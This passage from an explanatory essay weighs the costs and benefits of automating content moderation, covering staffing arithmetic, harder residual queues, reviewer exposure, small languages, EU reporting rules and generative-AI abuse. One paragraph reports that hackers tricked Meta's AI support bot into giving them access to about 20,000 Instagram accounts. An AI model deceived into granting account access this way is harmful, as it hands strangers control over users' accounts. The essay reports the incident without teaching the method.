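The queue for human review shrinks by 80 per cent, but the number of staff needed to clear it falls by only 40 per cent. If a manager cut the team by 80 per cent to match the queue, the remaining 56 people would have one minute for each case that needs three, and would have to guess or let the queue grow.

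The model also creates some work. If it gets 3 per cent of its 80,000 daily decisions wrong, it makes 2,400 mistakes a day. If one in ten of the affected users appeals and each appeal takes five minutes, the appeals add 20 hours of reviewing a day, or three to four more people. Checking a 2 per cent sample of the model's decisions would take another two. Automation still saves a great deal of labour. With the same assumptions, a model that settled 90 per cent of the posts would leave work for 83 reviewers, which is 30 per cent of the original team and three times as many as a 90 per cent staff cut would leave.

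When a model decides the cases it scores with high confidence, human reviewers are usually left with a harder queue. Some easy cases still reach them because the model gives those low scores, and it wrongly decides some hard cases with high confidence. But a reviewer who used to get a run of obvious spam between difficult decisions now gets mostly difficult ones, so a quota set for the old queue is unreasonable for the new one.

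### Exposure, speed and consistency

TikTok defended the London cuts partly by saying reviewers would see less distressing material, according to Not Ltd's *TikTok cuts threaten hundreds of UK content moderator jobs amid AI shift*. This is a strong argument, given the harm the work has done to reviewers in Nairobi and elsewhere. Whether it holds for those who keep their jobs depends on which cases the software takes. A video of a beheading is horrible but easy to classify, so a model can handle it without anyone having to watch. A message that might be an adult grooming a child is hard to classify, and reviewers will see more of those in a shift than before. The remaining staff may therefore find the work more distressing, even though total exposure falls.

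A model can review a post in seconds at any hour, and a company can add capacity within minutes when a war or an election causes a surge in reports. Meta says its systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Even a mediocre model could be an improvement for people whose language had no reviewers.

Consistency is a less clear advantage. Two reviewers may read the drug rule differently and so decide identical posts differently, while one model with one set of instructions should treat them much the same. But if the model always takes "blues" to mean opioids, it will wrongly remove posts about music across the whole platform, while a reviewer making the same mistake will remove only some of them before a colleague notices.

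Anyone who finds such a fault can also exploit it repeatedly. Meta's March announcement promoted an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and help locked-out users. Hackers later tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reports. A support bot is not a moderation system, but people try to deceive both. The same story might have fooled a human support worker, but probably not for so many accounts.

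### Small languages and local knowledge

Automation can remove a small language's reviewers altogether. On the hypothetical platform, a language with 500 flagged posts a day would occupy one or two people. Once a model handles 80 per cent of the posts, the other 100 take five hours, which is less than one person's shift, and one person can't cover nights and holidays anyway. The company will be tempted to machine-translate those posts and send them to a reviewer in another country, who may not know local meanings, such as a common first name that is also an insult.

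The jobs at risk in Dublin included those of experts on particular markets and languages, people who write the rules, and specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm, according to an open letter from the staff's union that Israel quotes. The Dublin office did this work for much of Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. TikTok also planned to create new jobs, so it may keep some of the expertise, but the letter casts doubt on the idea that AI takes over only the repetitive work.

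The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many people review content in each official EU language, along with indicators of how accurate their automated systems are in each. Outsiders could therefore compare staffing and accuracy in Dutch and English before and after the cuts. If the number of Dutch-language reviewers at TikTok fell by half and its error rate in Dutch stayed the same, the case for automation would be much stronger.

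These counts can miss some losses. If TikTok replaced a German-speaking employee in Berlin with a German speaker at a vendor in Lisbon, the German count might stay the same even though someone with years of local experience had left. The Barcelona team also reviewed posts in Hebrew and Catalan, which were not official EU languages when Telus cut the jobs, so the counts may not show the loss of those reviewers.

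### Where the next experts come from

Meta says that experts will design, train and oversee its AI systems. Many of the field's experts have done the jobs that AI is replacing, including 13 of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees. Dave Willner started at Facebook by helping users reset their passwords, which Meta's AI assistant now does. He later wrote the company's first content policies, which few people could have done without having seen what users post.

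A company could train people in other ways, such as having new policy staff spend six months on the hardest queue or check samples of the model's decisions. Both would cost money, and a newcomer who starts with the hardest cases has no easy ones to learn from. The models also learn from human decisions, so a company that employs fewer reviewers will have fewer fresh decisions to train them on when slang changes or a new kind of scam appears.

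### Attackers use the same technology

Kelley and colleagues, who argue for using generative AI to defend against online abuse, held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants in all five fields thought the technology helped both attackers and defenders. Attackers can produce more material, faster and with less skill, and the experts expected them to outpace existing defences at first. They expected defenders to catch up later by using AI to detect and investigate abuse, answer propaganda, and spare moderators some of the worst material.

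These are forecasts by experienced people, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells generative AI. The workshops are better evidence of what the field expects than of how well the tools work. Still, one episode the researchers describe shows why hiring alone isn't enough. In 2023, a single viral meme gave the child-protection clearinghouse NCMEC its first day with a million reports. Staff coped only because software grouped the copies, which let them settle many reports with one decision.

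Generative AI could produce a million different images instead of a million copies, which would make grouping much less useful. At one minute per image, the invented platform would need almost 2,800 reviewers on duty to review them all in a day, ten times its original team. No company would keep that many reviewers on staff in case of such a surge, so the first pass would have to be automated. People would still have to decide which images showed a real child who needed help, and those are among the cases where local knowledge and experience matter most.
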